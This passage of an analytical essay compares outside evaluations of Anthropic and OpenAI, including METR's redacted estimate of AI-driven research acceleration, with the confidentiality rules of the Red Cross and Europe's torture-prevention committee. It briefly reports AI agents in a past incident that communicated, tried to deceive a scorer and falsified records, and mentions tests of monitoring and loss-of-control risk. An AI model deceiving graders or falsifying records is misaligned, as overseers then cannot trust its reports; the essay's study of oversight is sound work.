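METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and is rewarded for success. OpenAI chose the run, but METR sets its own priorities within it and can sample versions of the model saved during training. METR and OpenAI have also provisionally agreed on another test of OpenAI's monitoring. Goodfire will publish some results, but its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve their models. Mowshowitz thought Goodfire's role looked like contract work, which seems fair.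 The work may make the models safer, but it gives outsiders little basis for judging the company.

Apollo's publication terms are the most detailed. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not do so just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. It cannot publish what employees say in discussions unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. The confirmation rule protects employees who misremember a detail or speak imprecisely, but it also gives OpenAI some control over one of the best ways to learn about unwritten practices.

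| | METR at Anthropic (announced in October) | Four assessors at OpenAI (announced in November) |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six METR staff | Apollo (six people for four months), METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Tools and systems, close to what Anthropic's own risk assessors can use | Resources chosen for each project, such as saved versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring records |
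| Scope | Assessments of risk across Anthropic's models and safety practices | A separate agreed subject for each assessor |
| Publication | METR publishes, and Anthropic has no veto | Assessors publish, but OpenAI may ask them to delay |
| Redaction | Narrow redactions that Anthropic may require | Confidential information, which may include the evidence for a conclusion |

Anthropic offers broader access, which matters most for finding problems that nobody thought to put in a contract. An evaluator with such access may come across an internal system that an agreed scope would have left out. OpenAI's offer brings in more organisations with different methods, so a weakness in one assessor's approach is less likely to affect all the results.

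Neither offer gives an evaluator authority over the company. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Gyges also questions METR's independence, quoting METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. The argument about revocable access is hard to dispute, since Anthropic invited METR in and no law requires it to let METR stay. The argument about social ties is stronger when readers cannot see the evidence and must rely on the evaluator's judgement, as was the case three weeks after the October announcement.

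### How far AI speeds up research at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on 5 November. It addressed whether AI was already helping Anthropic build better AI faster, and by how much, which no public test could settle. If each generation of models speeds up work on the next, outsiders have less time to notice a danger and respond.

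METR's work ran from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, held about 15 interviews, and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that METR saw scores for unreleased models and the dates on which most employees could start using them. Anthropic could decline individual requests, but METR got more access than it had expected. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself and was not given the chance, so it relied on Anthropic's measurements of what the models could do.

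Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A true multiple of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of an index, designed by the research group Epoch AI, that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR found that the score rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic made nearly as much progress in one year as it would previously have made in two. The interval allows for error in each model's score but not for METR's choice of models or its assumptions about the difficulty of the benchmark tasks. Other reasonable choices gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of them fitted the data about equally well.

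When METR included other developers' models in the analysis, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. A slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could also have made the later rise look larger than it was.

The cause of the acceleration was harder to establish. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher described trying far more ideas because AI had removed a day or two of programming from each, while another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls on the company's messaging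 system, employees estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR gave these estimates little weight. A researcher who can set up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait for a training run, and many quick experiments lead nowhere.

Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, considered the central finding significant despite these doubts, partly because METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), which carried an Associated Press report, summarized the result as Anthropic developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. But METR's estimate covered only tasks with clear answers, and its baseline was a period of a year and a half.

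### The evidence Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the November assessment. METR could say when the company had done so and whether a finding depended significantly on the redacted material. METR reported that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic responsible for its policy on scaling up models safely, publicly defended the redactions. He acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to develop AI faster.

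METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Together, the table and notes in the text cover every redaction that mattered to METR's conclusions. This improves on METR's May report on four companies, in which it mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant, because readers can now see where the argument has gaps. But METR warned that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove, and that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. A list of missing items does not help readers choose between those interpretations.

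The redactions therefore affect some conclusions much more than others. Outsiders can challenge METR's analysis of benchmark scores, because METR set out the alternatives and how each would change the estimate. But the 80% figure is METR's own guess, based partly on material the public cannot see. METR conceded that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

In its earlier reviews of Anthropic, METR also said whether it agreed with the company's reasons for each cut. In November, as Brinsa points out, it recorded Anthropic's reason without endorsing it. Readers know Anthropic's stated reason for removing the evidence but have no independent assessment of whether the company needed to remove so much.

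A right to remove anything non-public is broader than the narrow redactions Anthropic promised in October. The assessment started two months before that announcement, so it is a poor test of whether Anthropic will keep its promise. But it does show how much the wording matters, because nearly everything an embedded evaluator learns is non-public. A company with this broader right can remove almost all of the evidence without changing the conclusions.

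The November terms still served readers better than the veto Anthropic had held over METR's reviews in March and May. METR could now publish its conclusion with a warning about the missing evidence, whereas Anthropic could have used the veto to block an unfavourable conclusion entirely.

### Two versions of the "factor of 2"

On the same day as its assessment, METR published a review of part of Anthropic's August risk report. METR had read both the private and public versions, which differed on the question it had been studying.

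In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga (2026) reported at the time that Anthropic had become less confident in this judgement, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in its models. Readers therefore knew that the claim was uncertain, but not how close the company's own estimate was to two. According to Brinsa, the central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic considered this more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using the private figures, METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's main measures, and thought "roughly two" was more informative than "less than two".

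The public sentence was not false, since the estimate of 1.97 is below two and Anthropic thought the true figure was probably lower. But a reader could reasonably have taken "not yet" to mean that the company was some distance from two, when Anthropic privately thought it might already have passed it.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models the company had on 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. The difference mattered for safety policy because such a threshold is supposed to prompt attention before the danger is serious. Confidently saying that a borderline model has not crossed it defeats part of that purpose.

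The public probably learned of the difference only because an evaluator had read both versions. Even then, the difference took nearly three months to become public, and models that speed up research can change a good deal in that time.

### Cotra's case for publishing the evidence

The November assessment did not meet a standard that Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face incident, had proposed six weeks earlier. Writing in a personal capacity, Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outside investigators should publish as much as possible of the evidence behind their conclusions. Readers would still have to trust an evaluator not to lie, but they would not have to trust its judgement on difficult scientific questions.

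Cotra believes the study of loss-of-control risk, the danger that people can no longer direct or stop an AI system, is still immature. There is no settled method for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, and companies' public claims are too vague to verify and leave out some important questions. An auditor who checks those claims against a standard is starting too late, because nobody yet knows what the standard should be. Cotra wants investigators to produce new evidence, much as scientists do, and sees three benefits in making it public.

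Companies would learn from one another. To agree on serious standards, each needs to know what the others do in enough detail to try it on its own systems. Legal and social barriers make it hard for competitors to share such details privately, so they mostly rely on each other's publications, which are rarely specific enough.

Scientists outside the companies could also take part. A catastrophe would harm them too, but they would gain much less than company employees from rapid development, so they would probably balance safety and speed differently.

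Publishing methods and evidence would also let outsiders judge the evaluators. If an evaluator publishes only a verdict, a careful investigation and a superficial one can look the same, which makes it easier for a company to get away with choosing a friendly evaluator. Publishing the reasoning would also partly answer Gyges' complaint about METR's social ties, since readers who can check the reasoning have less need to know about the investigators' personal connections.

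Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) instead has evaluators verify or disprove specific safety claims and report the results publicly. This model copes better with redaction because an evaluator can report whether a claim held up while keeping most of the supporting data private. But the verdict depends on the quality of the evaluator's tests, and Cotra objects that nobody has agreed on what good tests would be. Apollo's approach will become more useful as the science matures. For now, its reports will need to show enough of their methods for other researchers to dispute them.

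The main reply to Cotra is that some evidence would help competitors or attackers. Cotra partly agrees, accepting that perfect transparency is impossible because staff time is limited and intellectual property needs protection. Even the Hugging Face report left out METR's code and its instructions to its AI analysts. Cotra still thinks a careful reader of that report could interpret the events about as well as its authors.

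The Hugging Face report suggests that the risk of published details helping attackers is often manageable. OpenAI allowed METR to publish how the agents communicated, tried to deceive the scorer and falsified records. These details could help someone plan a similar attack, but every other developer can also learn from them which weaknesses to look for. The same reasoning would not apply to instructions for making a weapon, because publishing those would help defenders much less.

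Anthropic's worry about competitors deserves weight even from people who don't care about the company's profits. If AI development is already moving dangerously fast, evidence that shows other developers how to speed up could increase the risk to everyone. Cotra wants companies to copy each other's safety methods, whereas the November assessment concerned methods of going faster. An evaluator could, without contradicting itself, favour publishing evidence about safety methods and withholding much of the evidence about how to speed up.

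Some evidence falls into both categories, however. A detailed account of how Anthropic's staff use AI agents could help a competitor work faster and also show how much of the research people still supervise. Anthropic decides how to treat such cases, and it profits from keeping competitors behind whether or not publication would endanger anyone. Outsiders cannot tell from the redactions whether Anthropic acted mainly to prevent harm or to protect its business.

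The worry about competitors does not explain the wording of the August report. Acknowledging that the acceleration might already exceed a factor of two would have given other developers almost no information about how to achieve it.

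## The Red Cross and confidential dialogue with detaining authorities

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), founded in Geneva in 1863, has kept its findings confidential in return for access for far longer than any AI evaluator. It visits people detained by governments and armed groups during wars and other violence, and normally reports what it finds only to the authorities responsible. Anthropic and OpenAI decided what METR had to leave out, whereas the ICRC sets its own confidentiality rule. It expects governments to follow the rule too, and has published the conditions under which it may break it.

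### How a visit works

The ICRC asks the detaining authority to accept five conditions before its delegates begin:

- They may see every prisoner who falls within the ICRC's remit.
- They may enter all the places where the authority holds those prisoners.
- They may speak in private with any prisoner they choose.
- They may repeat their visits.
- The authority gives them a list of the prisoners or lets them draw one up.

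These conditions make it harder to stage a visit. An authority that chooses which prisoners the delegates meet can choose well-treated ones, and few people will complain about a guard who is standing in the room. Return visits let delegates ask for the same prisoners by name and find out whether anyone has punished them for talking.

A visit without these conditions can mislead the visitor. In June 1944, the SS let an ICRC delegate, Maurice Rossel, tour Theresienstadt, a ghetto and transit camp in occupied Bohemia, after painting the buildings and deporting thousands of inmates to make the camp look less crowded. Rossel had no private conversations with inmates and wrote a favourable report.

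Delegates normally talk to the commander at the start and end of a visit, which lets them raise urgent problems on the spot. In between, they tour the premises and interview prisoners. They then send the authorities a written report and check on later visits whether anything has changed. The visits also help families. In Israel, according to The National (2026), delegates used to bring prisoners news from home and find out whether people reported missing by their relatives were in custody.

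In wars between states, the Geneva Conventions require governments to admit ICRC delegates, with a narrow and temporary exception for military necessity. In civil wars, the ICRC can only offer its services, and a government may refuse.

*Action by the International Committee of the Red Cross* (2005), the ICRC's policy on violations of the laws of war, forbids a government that receives a report from sharing any part of it. This protects the government from embarrassment, but it also stops officials from quoting a single favorable sentence from a damning report. The ICRC has long reserved the right to publish the whole report if a government releases a misleading extract.

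### When private persuasion fails

Under the 2005 policy, the ICRC's silence depends on the authorities' commitment to take its recommendations into account. The ICRC still lists the policy among its current policy documents. Under a December 2012 document on its confidential approach, the ICRC likewise tries persuasion first and uses other means if persuasion fails.

The mildest alternative is what the ICRC calls humanitarian mobilisation. The ICRC quietly approaches a third party with influence over the authority, usually another government, and may share confidential information if strictly necessary. It does this only if it expects the third party to keep the matter confidential. It can appeal to the Geneva Conventions, in which every member state promised to "ensure respect" for the Conventions as well as obey them.

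The ICRC may also announce that its dialogue with an authority is going badly. It can mention the problem in general terms but does not describe the abuses in detail, classify them legally or reveal its recommendations. The announcement is meant to pressure the authority and to keep outsiders from mistaking the ICRC's silence for approval.

Public condemnation, in which the ICRC states that a party's acts violate the law, is exceptional. The ICRC requires all four of these conditions:

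1. The violations are serious, and they have either happened more than once or will probably happen again.
2. Delegates have seen the violations themselves, or reliable and verifiable sources have established that they happened and how extensive they were.
3. Confidential representations have failed to end the violations, and so has humanitarian mobilisation if the ICRC tried it.
4. Publicity is in the interest of the people affected or threatened.

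The fourth condition leaves the most room for judgement. The ICRC must consider people's long-term interests as well as their immediate ones, and it accepts a greater responsibility when it witnesses very serious events that the public doesn't know about. Even when all four conditions hold, the policy allows the ICRC to issue a condemnation but doesn't require it to. The ICRC does this under its own policy, whereas treaties give some torture-prevention committees the power to publish.

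### Why the ICRC refuses to testify

Detaining authorities have little reason to admit delegates who may later testify against them. The ICRC therefore gives no testimony or confidential documents in proceedings about particular violations. The ICRC (2016) gives two more reasons in a memorandum on the legal basis for this refusal. Confidential criticism can reach the people responsible while the abuse is still going on, whereas a trial comes afterwards. Delegates also move around war zones without armed protection, so their safety depends partly on fighters believing that they are not gathering evidence. Staff must keep what they learn confidential even after they leave the organization.

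The leading case is *Prosecutor v. Simić*, in which prosecutors at the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia wanted to call a former ICRC employee as a witness. On 27 July 1999 the judges held that the ICRC had a right to prevent this. They reasoned that the Geneva Conventions gave the ICRC a unique task, that it needed confidentiality to do this task effectively, and that states had accepted this when they joined the Conventions. They found the same right in customary international law, relying on the 188 ratifications of the Conventions and on how states had generally treated the ICRC. Judge David Hunt disagreed that the protection should be absolute and would have weighed it against the need for the evidence in each case.

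The International Criminal Court later adopted the privilege in Rule 73 of its Rules of Procedure and Evidence. ICRC information cannot be disclosed in court unless the ICRC waives the protection, raises no objection or has already made the information public. Judges who consider the material very important must consult the ICRC, but they cannot overrule it. According to the ICRC, the states that negotiated the rules gave no other organisation this protection. By April 2015 the ICRC also had privileges and immunities in 103 countries, and its newer agreements oblige governments to keep its reports out of legal proceedings. Workplace ombuds offices claim a similar privilege, usually with a weaker legal basis.

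Rule 73 limits the damage to justice by letting the court hear the same facts from anyone who learned them independently of the ICRC, such as a former prisoner or guard. The privilege does the most damage when the other witnesses are dead or too frightened to speak.

### October 1942

By the autumn of 1942 the ICRC had received many reports of the deportation and killing of Jews in German-occupied Europe. Its private channel had already failed in April, when the German Red Cross told it to expect no information about "non-Aryan" detainees and to stop asking. The ICRC had a treaty right to visit prisoners of war, but no treaty then gave it access to civilians in concentration camps.

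On 14 October its governing members met in Geneva to consider a public appeal. The draft covered the treatment of civilians in general terms and did not name Germany or the Jews. Most members had initially favoured issuing it. Philipp Etter, a member and that year's president of Switzerland, opposed it, as did the diplomat Carl Burckhardt. The members dropped the appeal. Its opponents expected it to achieve nothing and feared it would endanger the ICRC's work for prisoners of war.

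The delegates kept visiting British, American and other Western prisoners. Staying silent gained nothing comparable for the Jews, and it did not get the delegates into the camps where about three million Soviet prisoners of war died. A public appeal might not have saved either group. The Allied governments publicly condemned the extermination of the Jews on 17 December 1942, and the killing continued. But Germany could dismiss the Allies as enemies. An appeal from a neutral organisation might have persuaded more people to hide, or more officials in neutral countries to let refugees in.

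The ICRC has since opened its wartime archives, but historians can't establish from them whether Germany would have ended the prisoner-of-war visits in response. In 2015 Peter Maurer, then the ICRC's president, said the organisation had failed and lost its moral compass.

The ICRC's later conditions for condemnation would probably have favoured speaking out, because the crimes were enormous, the evidence was substantial and private approaches had failed. But those conditions refer to the interest of the people affected by a violation, and include no rule for weighing those people against a different group whom the ICRC can still help. The conditions therefore do not settle the dilemma that the members thought they faced.

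### Abu Ghraib, 2003 and 2004

In mid-October 2003 ICRC delegates visited Abu Ghraib, a prison near Baghdad run by the US Army, and found prisoners naked in bare, dark cells. They broke off the visit and demanded an explanation. A military intelligence officer told them this treatment was part of the process. The ICRC raised its findings with the prison's commanders. A reply dated 24 December, signed by Brigadier General Janis Karpinski, defended isolating some prisoners as a military necessity. In February 2004 the ICRC gave the US-led coalition a longer report on its prisons in Iraq.

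Much of the abuse that made Abu Ghraib notorious happened after the October visit. The photograph of a hooded man standing on a box with wires attached to his hands dates from 4 November. Guards also moved several unregistered prisoners around the prison to hide them from a visiting ICRC team, according to an Army inquiry led by Major General Antonio Taguba.

In January 2004 a soldier, Joseph Darby, gave the photographs to Army investigators, who opened the criminal inquiry that the ICRC's warnings had not prompted. CBS broadcast some of the photographs on 28 April, and on 7 May the *Wall Street Journal* published the ICRC's leaked February report. The ICRC objected to the leak. Congressional hearings and the first court martial followed within weeks of the broadcast. This supports the pressure hypothesis, although the Army had started its criminal inquiry more than three months before the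 public saw any of the photographs.

The leaked report also contains good evidence that private dialogue can work. In July 2003 the ICRC had sent the coalition about 50 allegations of ill-treatment in the military intelligence section of Camp Cropper, at Baghdad airport. The section closed soon afterwards and its prisoners moved to an ordinary internment facility. The ICRC then observed that ill-treatment of these prisoners by military intelligence fell sharply and even stopped, although interrogations continued. Private dialogue with the same army in the same year therefore seems to have worked at one prison and failed at another. Outsiders know about both results only because of the leak, and they can't tell which was more typical because most of the ICRC's other reports on US detention remain secret.

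The ICRC defended its silence by saying that the authorities were acting on some of its recommendations and that it could lose access to prisoners if it went public. Its experience at Guantánamo Bay suggests that it could have made some criticisms publicly without losing access. In October 2003, the same month as the visit to Abu Ghraib, Christophe Girod, its senior official in Washington, publicly criticised the indefinite detention of prisoners at Guantánamo, and the visits there continued. However, Girod criticised the prisoners' legal position but revealed nothing that delegates had seen in the cells, and a government might react differently to such a disclosure.

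### Myanmar, 2007

The ICRC publicly condemned Myanmar's military government on 29 June 2007, when its president, Jakob Kellenberger, accused the government of major and repeated violations. The army was forcing thousands of convicts to carry its supplies through dangerous areas, and soldiers near the Thai border were destroying villagers' food and restricting their movements. Kellenberger said the ICRC had repeatedly raised these abuses in private without result.

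By then the ICRC had little access left to lose. It had visited Myanmar's prisons from 1999 until late 2005, when the authorities began insisting that members of pro-government organisations accompany its delegates. That would have ended private interviews, so the visits stopped. In 2006 the government also ordered the ICRC to close its field offices.

The 2007 condemnation gave the world a credible account of what the army was doing, but it didn't restore the ICRC's access to the prisons. Visits resumed only in 2013, under a new government carrying out wider political reforms, so the statement probably deserves little credit. The earlier visits had let delegates see prisoners and register their names for more than six years. Because the reports are secret, outsiders cannot tell how much treatment improved then, or how early the ICRC knew about the convict porters.

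Myanmar is therefore poor evidence that condemnation leads governments to withdraw access, since the Red Cross had already lost it. It does show a weakness in treating condemnation as a last resort. An organisation that waits until a government has shut it out has little to lose by speaking, but its information is getting old and it can no longer visit to check whether anything changes.

### Israel since October 2023

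The ICRC visited Palestinian security prisoners in Israel from 1967 until the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. Israel then stopped the visits and stopped telling the ICRC whom it was holding. The law professors Shany and Cohen (2026) write in *Justice Delayed, Justice Denied* that the government never clearly explained the change. They mention concerns about security inside prisons and the refusal of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad to let the ICRC see Israeli hostages. They also think the ICRC's public criticism of the war in October 2023 may have contributed. If it did, that would support the ICRC's belief that speaking out puts access at risk, but too much else was happening for anyone to isolate the effect.

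The hostages only partly explain Israel's restrictions on Red Cross visits. In October 2025, after the last living hostages had returned, the defence minister, Israel Katz, issued an order banning Red Cross visits to prisoners held as "unlawful combatants". The New Arab's *Israel bans Red Cross visits to detained Palestinians* reports that Katz said visits would seriously harm the state's security.

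Four Israeli human rights organisations took the government to court over the ban in February 2024. They named the ICRC as a party, but it asked the judges to remove it because taking part might complicate its work. Its neutrality therefore left it to other organisations to seek a court ruling. The government asked for about 30 postponements, according to Shany and Cohen, and the Supreme Court did not rule until 3 June 2026.

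The court then held unanimously that the ban was unlawful. Justice Daphne Barak-Erez, who wrote the main judgment, also considered a late offer by the prime minister to open five facilities without allowing personal interviews. She found it inadequate because these interviews were a central part of ICRC visits. She added that visits could help Israel refute claims of mistreatment. Israel may not publish the ICRC's reports, so most of that benefit would have to come from the fact that visits take place, which gives a government a reason to want visits that look real but reveal little.

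An ICRC spokesperson told Al-Monitor (2026) that the organisation was ready to resume visits. On 9 July, however, the prison service issued a directive with new limits, The Wire reports. Israel National News' *Haaretz against Ben Gvir* (2026) lists them. The ICRC may visit once a quarter and must submit a list of no more than five prisoners beforehand. It may not see anyone the service classes as particularly dangerous, holds in isolation or is investigating. Each conversation may last at most half an hour, and the facility's commander can cut it short. If the quota covers the whole system, the ICRC could meet at most 20 of the more than 9,000 prisoners each year.

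The conversations would also be less useful. According to Israelinfo's *БАГАЦ отказался отменять жесткие ограничения ШАБАС на визиты Красного Креста*, a Russian-language news report of 12 November 2026, delegates used to go into the cells and could talk to several prisoners at once behind closed doors, with no guards present. Under the new rules, they must speak to one prisoner at a time, through a partition and over an intercom, and can no longer demand a medical examination for a prisoner.

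On 9 September an ICRC team toured part of an Israeli military detention facility. It had no contact with detainees, and the ICRC called the tour a step towards "proper visits". Later that month the Supreme Court found that the government was violating the June ruling and gave it until 11 October to explain how visits would resume (Swan, 2026, *Give Red Cross access to Palestinian prisoners, Israel's Supreme Court demands*). But in November the same three judges closed the contempt proceedings and left the prison service's limits in place. They relied on the state's assurance that it was ready to arrange individual meetings, and said they might return to the matter.

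No visit had taken place by 12 November. Oded Feller, a lawyer for one of the organisations that brought the case, told Israelinfo that the ICRC had made clear it would not work on these terms, and complained that the court had made its own judgment ineffective. The ICRC said only that it was talking to the authorities and hoped to resume visits soon under the standards it uses worldwide.

Refusing the restricted visits is a painful choice, because even a supervised half-hour could help the prisoner who gets it. Such visits would also let the government say that the Red Cross was visiting its prisons, while delegates learned almost nothing about how it treated other prisoners. The ICRC is probably right to hold out for private interviews with prisoners it chooses. But the prisoners bear the consequences, and Shany and Cohen write that conditions deteriorated sharply while the court case was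 pending.

Confidential dialogue kept these prisons open to the ICRC for 56 years, a considerable achievement, but it gave the ICRC no way to stay once the government wanted it out. It is unknown how much abuse the visits prevented, because the reports are secret. Conditions worsened after 2023, but this doesn't show how much the visits had helped, because the minister responsible for the prisons also had a declared policy of making conditions harsher.

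### Prisoners of the Russia-Ukraine war

The Third Geneva Convention obliges both Russia and Ukraine to let the ICRC visit all their prisoners of war. Its delegates have seen some prisoners on each side, but in 2025 the ICRC still said publicly that it lacked full access. In July 2022, an explosion killed about 50 Ukrainian prisoners at Olenivka, in Russian-held territory. The ICRC asked to visit the site but did not get access.

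Private dialogue has brought some visits and allowed some prisoners to exchange messages with their families. It has not prevented torture. Most released Ukrainian prisoners interviewed by UN monitors described torture. The ICRC keeps its delegates' findings confidential, so outsiders cannot compare the camps that delegates entered with those that stayed closed to them.

### Critics and the ICRC's replies

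Some of the ICRC's most influential critics were French doctors who had served with Red Cross teams in Biafra during Nigeria's civil war in the late 1960s. They objected to staying silent about the suffering they saw there, and several of them helped found Médecins Sans Frontières in 1971. The organization treats patients and also speaks publicly about what its staff witness.

Other critics accuse the ICRC of being too timid to obtain access in the first place. President Volodymyr Zelensky of Ukraine complained in October 2022 that it had not done enough to reach Olenivka. Israel National News reports a similar complaint in Israel that the ICRC visited none of the 251 hostages taken on 7 October and failed to pressure Hamas.

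The ICRC answers that it cannot force its way into a prison or a tunnel, and that blaming it for someone else's refusal does not help the prisoners. It also points to work that depends on all sides accepting it. Its teams carried released hostages out of Gaza, and the ICRC reports that it has continued to act as a neutral intermediary between Israel and Lebanon, even without access to Israeli prisons. This is a fair reply to demands for results that only the captors could deliver, but it does not show that the ICRC pressed the captors as hard as it could. Outsiders cannot tell whether it did, because the talks are confidential.

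The ICRC answers the older complaint about its silence by saying that different organisations should do different jobs. Its memorandum on privilege describes the confidential method as "distinct, but complementary" to prosecution and public campaigning. The Israeli case illustrates this division, because four campaigning organisations could sue while the ICRC kept talking to the government. The division works less well when delegates are the only outsiders who know about an abuse, because nobody else can campaign about it. The ICRC recognises in its own policy that its responsibility is greater in such cases.

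The ICRC acts in the prisoner's interest and publishes the conditions under which it will end its confidentiality, and this is the feature of its work most relevant to auditors of AI developers. Under its policy, the decision to speak publicly depends on whether publicity would help the people at risk, and sparing a government embarrassment is not a listed reason for silence. Evaluators' contracts with AI developers, by contrast, mainly protect the developer's information. An evaluator could state in advance that it answers to the people a dangerous model might harm, and publish the conditions under which it would warn them. It could also reserve the right to announce that its dialogue with a company had broken down, without revealing any technical details, so that a developer who agreed to these terms could not quietly end the arrangement.

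## Torture-prevention committees that may publish when a state refuses to cooperate

A government fighting a civil war can turn the ICRC away, and the ICRC follows its own policy on when to speak out. By contrast, the 46 members of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, have accepted a treaty that obliges them to admit inspectors from the European Committee for the Prevention of Torture (CPT) and allows the CPT to criticise them publicly if they refuse to cooperate.

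### The right to enter

The Council of Europe's *European Convention for the Prevention of Torture* (1987) covers every place where a public authority deprives people of their liberty, including police stations, psychiatric hospitals and immigration centres. The convention's committee, the CPT, must tell a government that it intends to visit the country, but may then enter any of these places at any time. Delegates can move freely inside, interview detainees in private and contact anyone else who may have useful information.

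A government may object to the time or place of a visit only in exceptional circumstances. It must cite national defence, public safety, serious disorder, someone's medical condition or an urgent interrogation about a serious crime. The government and the CPT must then consult at once and seek agreement on how the CPT can do its work. Until the visit takes place, the government must give the CPT information about any detainee concerned. An objection is therefore meant only to delay a visit. Even a short delay can matter during an interrogation, because detainees face the greatest risk of torture soon after arrest.

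After each visit the CPT sends the government a report with recommendations. The report, the information behind it and the discussions that follow are confidential, and members must keep them so even after they leave. *European Convention for the Prevention of Torture*, the text of the convention that the CPT issued in 2002, protects members from being sued or prosecuted over their official work and makes the CPT's papers inviolable. Unlike the ICRC, the CPT must waive a member's immunity if the immunity would obstruct justice and waiving it would not harm the CPT's work.

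The government decides whether the CPT's report becomes public. If it asks for publication, the CPT must publish the report along with any government comments. Otherwise, the report stays secret.

Article 10(2) limits the value of that veto. If a state "fails to co-operate or refuses to improve the situation", the CPT may make a public statement, but only if two-thirds of its members agree and the state has had a chance to respond. At the end of 2025 the CPT had 42 members in post, so a statement required 28 votes. The CPT is not obliged to make one, so a state that ignores every recommendation may still escape public criticism.

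### From secret reports to automatic publication

Governments now agree to publish most reports. According to its *35th General Report* (2026), the CPT had sent 546 reports by the end of 2025, of which 46 remained unpublished. Russia accounted for 23 of those and Turkey for seven. Most of the other 16 were probably just recent, since the CPT published reports on most of the countries concerned during 2026. The CPT's *Preventing torture in Europe* (2026) puts the total published by 4 November 2026 at 518.

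By early 2026, 20 states had agreed in advance to the publication of all future reports. San Marino became the eighteenth in 2025, and the United Kingdom and Latvia followed in early 2026. These governments give up the option of publishing favourable reports while withholding damaging ones.

Automatic publication can also make reports public while they are still useful. Albania accepts it, and in September 2026 the CPT published its report on a visit made that January and February. Turkey decides case by case whether to allow publication. In October 2026 the CPT (2026) published four reports on Turkey, including one on psychiatric hospitals and care homes that delegates had visited in 2018. A report published eight years after a visit can still help historians and former patients, but it reveals little about how those institutions treat people now.

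Automatic publication is evidence against the strongest version of the candour hypothesis, which predicts that institutions will shut out visitors whose findings will become public. These 20 states can't do that without breaking or leaving the treaty. They also get some time to act in private, because delegates give ministers their first findings at the end of a visit and the report appears months later. The publication figures don't show whether guards and officials speak less freely when they know a report will come out.

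### Twelve public statements

The CPT has used Article 10(2) sparingly in more than three decades of visiting places of detention. Its *Public statements* lists eleven cases up to July 2024, and the CPT added a twelfth, on Russia, that November. It regards a statement as a last resort and first tries measures such as talks with ministers, which it held in six countries in 2025 outside its normal visits. The CPT complains that, in private dialogue, some governments respond to findings of police violence by reciting the laws against it, as if a legal ban proved that the violence could not have happened.

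| State | Statements | Main subject | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey | 1992, 1996 | Torture in police custody | Better safeguards and much less torture from 1999, then a partial reversal |
| Russia | 2001, 2003, 2007, 2019, 2024 | Torture and impunity in Chechnya (the first four) | Most reports still secret; Russia left the treaty in 2026 |
| Greece | 2011 | Conditions for prisoners and detained migrants | Prisons still overcrowded in 2025 |
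| Bulgaria | 2015, 2021 | Police and prisons, then psychiatric hospitals and care homes | Talks about prisons and psychiatric care continued in November 2026 |
| Belgium | 2017 | Neglect of prisoners during staff strikes | A 2019 law required a minimum service during strikes |
| Azerbaijan | 2024 | Police ill-treatment and lack of cooperation | A further visit in 2025 and talks in 2026 |

Turkey is the best-known case of improvement. In late 1992 CPT delegates searched police headquarters in Ankara and Diyarbakır and found equipment that matched detainees' accounts of electric shocks and suspension by the arms. The CPT issued its first public statement that December. It found similar equipment at Istanbul's police headquarters in 1996 and issued a second statement on 6 December. Three months later Turkey's parliament shortened the time that police could hold security suspects before bringing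 them to a judge.

Turkey also came under pressure from the European Court of Human Rights, which ruled on 18 December 1996 that Turkish police had tortured a detainee, Zeki Aksoy, and had held him too long without bringing him before a judge. The larger improvement came later. Carver reports in *Detention safeguards* that successive governments introduced new protections from 1999 in the hope of joining the European Union, and that torture fell dramatically. It rose again in roughly the four years before 2015, as the authorities neglected many of those protections. Reformers may have learned from the CPT's findings what to fix, but the prospect of EU membership was probably a much stronger incentive than embarrassment.

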